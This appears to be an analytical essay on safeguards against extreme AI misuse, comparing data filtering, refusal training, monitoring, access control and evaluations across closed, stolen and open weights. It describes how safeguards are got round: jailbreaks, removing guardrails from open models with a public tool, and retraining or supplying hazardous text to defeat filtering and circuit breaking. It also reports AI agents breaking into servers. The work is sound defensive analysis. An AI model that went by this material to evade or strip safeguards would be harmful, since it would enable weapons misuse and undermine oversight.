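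GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, sorts current practice into five kinds of safeguard on three levels. Data filtering and post-training techniques change the model. Monitoring and access control operate when people use it. Pre-deployment evaluations help the developer decide whether and under what conditions to release the model, and improve the other four safeguards. An evaluation doesn't stop an attacker by itself, so it should get credit only for the decisions it changes.

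The main practical weakness of data filtering is that mistakes are slow to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards into a model, but warns that the experiments can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. If a filter misses an important topic, the developer may have to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the topic, whereas they can update a monitor without changing the model.

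For biological models with open weights, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that data filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them. It also predicts that language models will help people remove such safeguards. This affects any estimate of how hard a filter is to undo, because running the retraining takes skill, and a good coding assistant supplies some of it. More people could become able to use the necessary hardware even if its price stays at what Maiwald and colleagues calculated for their protein models.

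Post-training techniques include refusal training and most forms of unlearning. They take far less computing than retraining the model, and a developer can revise them often. But O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when the developer monitors every channel through which users reach the model. They take the many known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, as a sign that suppression is fragile even then.

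With monitoring, automated classifiers read prompts and answers and block those that look dangerous, and staff can review an account over a longer period. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Monitoring can therefore find serious misuse, but in this case the misuse had already begun when Anthropic found it, and the number of undetected cases is unknown.

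The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time in tests that allowed ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 0.067

So a single attempt would work about 7 per cent of the time. If the provider banned the attacker after three failures, his overall chance of success would be 1 − 0.933³, or about 19 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real attackers learn from each failure, and the result may not apply to requests for help with weapons. Still, a ban can limit an attacker's chance of success even when the filter sometimes fails, though it helps less if he can open another account.

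Access control addresses that last problem by checking who the user is. It can also help when the purpose of a request isn't clear from its text. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the guardrails on models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. A stricter classifier would have made this worse. The provider needed to know that the requests came from a company defending its own servers.

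*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that takes this into account:

1. The provider verifies some users, for example by checking their employer or university or by asking for the kind of identity check that banks carry out.
2. When the model produces an answer, the system assigns its content to risk categories.
3. The system checks whether the user has the verification that those categories require, and withholds the answer if not.

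The second step usually depends on a monitor that is smaller and less capable than the model it watches, so a user may get the model to answer in a form that the monitor fails to recognise. The paper suggests avoiding this gap by basing the classification on gradient routing, the family of training methods that includes selective gradient masking. It presents the framework as a first step, although its title implies more. Verification can't distinguish an honest virologist from a dishonest one, and an attacker can steal a login. Verification also takes time and money, which a student or a small laboratory may not have. Monitoring requires the provider to inspect private conversations.

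Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, warns that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. The more serious problem for a safeguard case may be that outsiders can't tell how unreliable these methods are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence of how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and says that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. A developer that won't disclose how often its monitoring fails can claim little credit for it.

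### Closed, stolen and open weights

GovAI's five practices can all protect a closed model, but most of them stop working once the weights leave the developer's servers. The table shows how each practice applies to a closed model, a stolen copy and a model whose weights the developer has published.

| Practice | Closed weights | Stolen weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Limits what every user can get from the model's memory | Helps until the thief retrains the model or supplies the text | Helps until a user retrains the model or supplies the text |
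| Post-training techniques | Help until a prompt gets round them | The thief can usually strip them out | Any user can usually strip them out |
| Monitoring | The provider can block and investigate misuse | None | None |
| Access control | The provider can choose and ban users | Has already failed | None once the weights are public |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Guides safeguards, and the provider can still withdraw the model | Can show beforehand how well to guard the weights | Gives the developer its last chance to hold the model back |

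In May 2026, the Financial Times showed how little protection post-training safeguards give an open model. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that Financial Times journalists used a freely available tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. In tests with the safety group Alice, altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons and malware. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the guardrails from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

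The newspaper's test didn't measure whether the answers were accurate enough to be useful. The tool only stops a model from refusing, so any hazardous knowledge in the answers was already in the weights. If the developers had kept that knowledge out, removing the refusals would have produced a model that complied with requests but contained much less hazardous knowledge. The test is therefore strong evidence against relying on refusals in open models, and a good reason to prefer filtering for those models.

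The Irish Times notes that OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its open GPT-OSS models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago worries that this could make a model naive and unable to detect malicious use. This concern matters more for a closed model, which can refuse when it detects malicious use. An attacker can strip the refusals out of an open model, so detection won't stop him. Detection may still help when an honest user doesn't notice that someone else is manipulating the model.

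Stolen and open models have lost the same protections, but they reach different people. Anyone able to steal weights from a leading company probably has money, technical skill and time, and a government may also have virologists. A filter that costs 80 dollars of computing to undo would hardly slow such a thief, and even tens of thousands of dollars for suitable text would be a small expense. Removal is one of the few protections left after a theft, but the thief is the adversary best equipped to undo it. Protecting the weights from theft is likely to do more good.

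An open release also reaches amateurs, who may not be able to select the right documents for retraining or judge the results. Removal probably deserves the most credit here, because amateurs face no other safeguard and their lack of expertise makes the filter harder to overcome. Filtering a closed model also limits the harm from a leak, because the same amateurs can get the weights if a thief publishes them.

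### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues tested defence in depth within the model itself by adding circuit breaking to their filtered models. In one version they also used latent adversarial training, which trains the model while its activations are disturbed in ways that push it towards unwanted answers. They compared these models with ones that had only one kind of defence. The table summarises how well each defence held up, treating the two versions of circuit breaking together.

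| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen example questions and answers in the prompt | Some resistance | Better than filtering | Best |
| Altering the model's activations | Weaker on multiple-choice questions | Weaker when the model doesn't see the options together | Best |
| Retraining on biology text | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner | Like filtering, perhaps slightly better |
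| Hazardous text in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Retraining, with hazardous text in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Each defence makes up for a weakness in the other. Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, but the model can still read a paper that a user supplies. Circuit breaking interferes with that reading, so a protected model could get a question wrong even when the answer was in the prompt. Neither defence seems to weaken the other, and models with both did about as well on the remaining tests.

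The defences in the last row fail because an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Circuit breaking is a change made after training, and further training reverses it. The attacker can then get around the filtering by supplying the missing information as text, which a filtered model can use as well as any other model.

Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can't do this, unless the provider sells fine-tuning without checking what customers train on. The combination could therefore work better for a closed model that already has monitoring and access control than for an open model, which has neither. That is a little discouraging, but the tests with supplied text used the easy open-book questions described earlier, so failing them is weak evidence that the model would give much practical help.

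### How much a second safeguard adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." If safeguard i misses a fraction mᵢ of attacks and all the safeguards fail independently, the fraction that gets through all of them is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If two safeguards each miss 5 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But if the second fails in 80 per cent of the cases where the first fails, together they miss 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, which is 16 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

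*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that measured how often safeguards fail together. The experiment put seven jailbreak defences on one open-weight model, including filters that look at the words of a prompt, a safety classifier and probes that read the model's internal activity. The researchers could compare 15 pairs of defences, and in every pair the two defences tended to fail together. The correlation φ, which is 0 when failures are independent, ranged from 0.30 to 0.75.

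For two safeguards with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the definition of φ gives

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If both miss rates are 5 per cent, the joint miss rate is 1.7 per cent for φ = 0.30 and 3.8 per cent for φ = 0.75. The 4 per cent example implies a φ of about 0.79, which is only slightly worse than the worst pair in the experiment. Even the best pair would let through nearly seven times as many attacks as independence implies.

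Most of this correlation seems to come from some attacks being harder to stop than others. When the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty, almost all the associations disappeared. Suppose 95 per cent of attacks are easy and each safeguard misses 1 per cent of them, while the other 5 per cent are hard and each safeguard misses 81 per cent of those. Each safeguard then misses 5 per cent overall. Even if the two fail independently within each group,

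joint miss rate = 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.81² ≈ 0.033

The overall failure rate is 3.3 per cent, and nearly all the failures are hard attacks. A skilled attacker won't bother with easy ones, and about 66 per cent of hard attacks get through. The average over all traffic is therefore a poor measure of how well the defences work against the person the developer most needs to stop.

The experiment covered only jailbreaks in a single message, and all seven defences depended on the same model. None of them removed knowledge or checked a user's identity. Safeguards that work in very different ways should share fewer weaknesses. A disguised question may get past both a refusal and a monitor, but it can't extract virology that the model never learned or get anyone through an identity check. This is a good argument for counting removal as a separate safeguard. The argument may fail for an attacker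 who is good at defeating every kind of safeguard, and researchers should test it by sending the same attacks to filtered and unfiltered models behind the same monitor.

### Removing knowledge and giving it back to trusted users

Filtering training data removes dual-use knowledge that some specialists need for legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues propose a database for trusted users that would restore their access to this knowledge through a closed model. This relies on the model's ability to use supplied text, the same ability that weakens filtering in open models. A gene therapist could consult papers on viral vectors through the model, while an anonymous customer would get the filtered model without access to those papers.

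Rathi and Radford mention that training the model further on the withheld material could also restore the knowledge. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, and infer that a developer could put dual-use content back reasonably efficiently, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an adversary. Compute alone doesn't explain that difference, since undoing a filter took little compute in the later protein experiments. But the developer already has the withheld documents, sorted and labelled, and an adversary would have to find or recreate them.

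A second model retrained on a specialist subject would probably understand it better than a model that reads a few extracts from a database. But the second model's weights would contain the dangerous knowledge, so a thief would prefer them to the original model's. With a database, a thief who stole the model's weights wouldn't get the knowledge, though he could try to steal the database too. The provider can also disconnect a user from the database as soon as something looks wrong.

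Removal and access control strengthen each other in this arrangement. Access control makes a broad filter more acceptable, because the people who lose most from the filter can get the knowledge back. The filter makes access control harder to evade, because someone who jailbreaks the public version still has to find the missing material elsewhere. The filter also lets monitoring staff concentrate on the few verified users who have access to the dangerous material.

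The arrangement suits virology much better than computer security. A provider can store papers about viruses in a database, but not the ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software, at least not in a form that a model without that ability could use. For cybersecurity, the provider would have to offer verified professionals a more capable model or fewer restrictions on the same one. None of this helps with open weights, because a user can build their own database, which the developer can't disconnect.

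### Objections to judging the whole deployment

A developer might cite defence in depth to excuse a weak removal. If no safeguard has to work alone, the developer can list a filter that does almost nothing as one of six protections in a safety case. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for the credit defined above. The developer would run the same attacks with and without the filter, first with all the other safeguards in place and then with each of them switched off in turn. A filter that makes no difference in any of these tests gets no credit.

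Weak safeguards may also do harm. Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning can interfere with a model's robustness, and that performance losses can compound when developers combine several safety techniques. Developers should therefore have to justify keeping a safeguard as well as explain what it does. Open weights lack monitoring and access control, so a developer that releases them shouldn't get credit for the protections it uses on a closed version of the same model.

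One argument is that filtering training data is pointless in a closed deployment. A model with a search tool can look up what the filter removed, so the provider needs monitoring to stop the model from using hazardous text it finds. If the monitoring can do that, it should also be able to stop the model from using hazardous text it remembers, so the filter adds nothing.

When monitoring is imperfect, the filter helps by making the user search for documents, put them into the conversation and ask follow-up questions. Each step gives the monitor another chance to detect him. The argument would be sound if monitoring either worked perfectly or failed completely. The filter does become less valuable as models get better at doing their own research, so that part of the argument is correct. If a model can find and understand everything it needs in one quick search, the extra activity may be too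 brief to matter.

A more serious problem for access control is that open models catch up quickly. Restricting a closed model only delays the danger if an open one soon offers the same dangerous help. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag behind leading closed models at less than a year. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October article in MIT Technology Review, says open models now trail by only a few months. It also mentions a report in which Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

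A delay can still be valuable, for instance if software companies use it to fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools. But the availability of comparable tools also limits how much credit filtering an open model deserves. An attacker choosing between a filtered model and an equally capable unfiltered one will take the unfiltered one. Filtering one open model therefore prevents little misuse unless the developers of rival models filter theirs too, or the filtered model is the most capable one available. So the policy question concerns the most dangerous model anyone has released, which a single company's safety case doesn't address.

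Policymakers could ban open models, but a ban would also affect defenders. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that open models widen access to defensive capability and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. Filtering offers a compromise in biology, since a developer could publish a useful model without its most specialised virology. But in computer security, defenders want the same skill that a filter would have to remove.

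In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that a serious government attempt to lock down AI capabilities would be both ineffective and damaging to freedom. She is responding to a strategy from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and build safeguards into AI systems. Toner would put the effort into making society more resilient.

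Her objection is strongest against a plan that needs safeguards to hold indefinitely. Safeguards that only delay misuse are easier to defend, provided that someone uses the delay to strengthen defences outside the model. Screening orders for dangerous DNA, improving vaccines and repairing software all reduce the harm an attacker can do with any model, including one trained on unfiltered data. Retraining a model or giving it a document containing the missing information can defeat a safeguard inside the model, but doesn't weaken these other defences.
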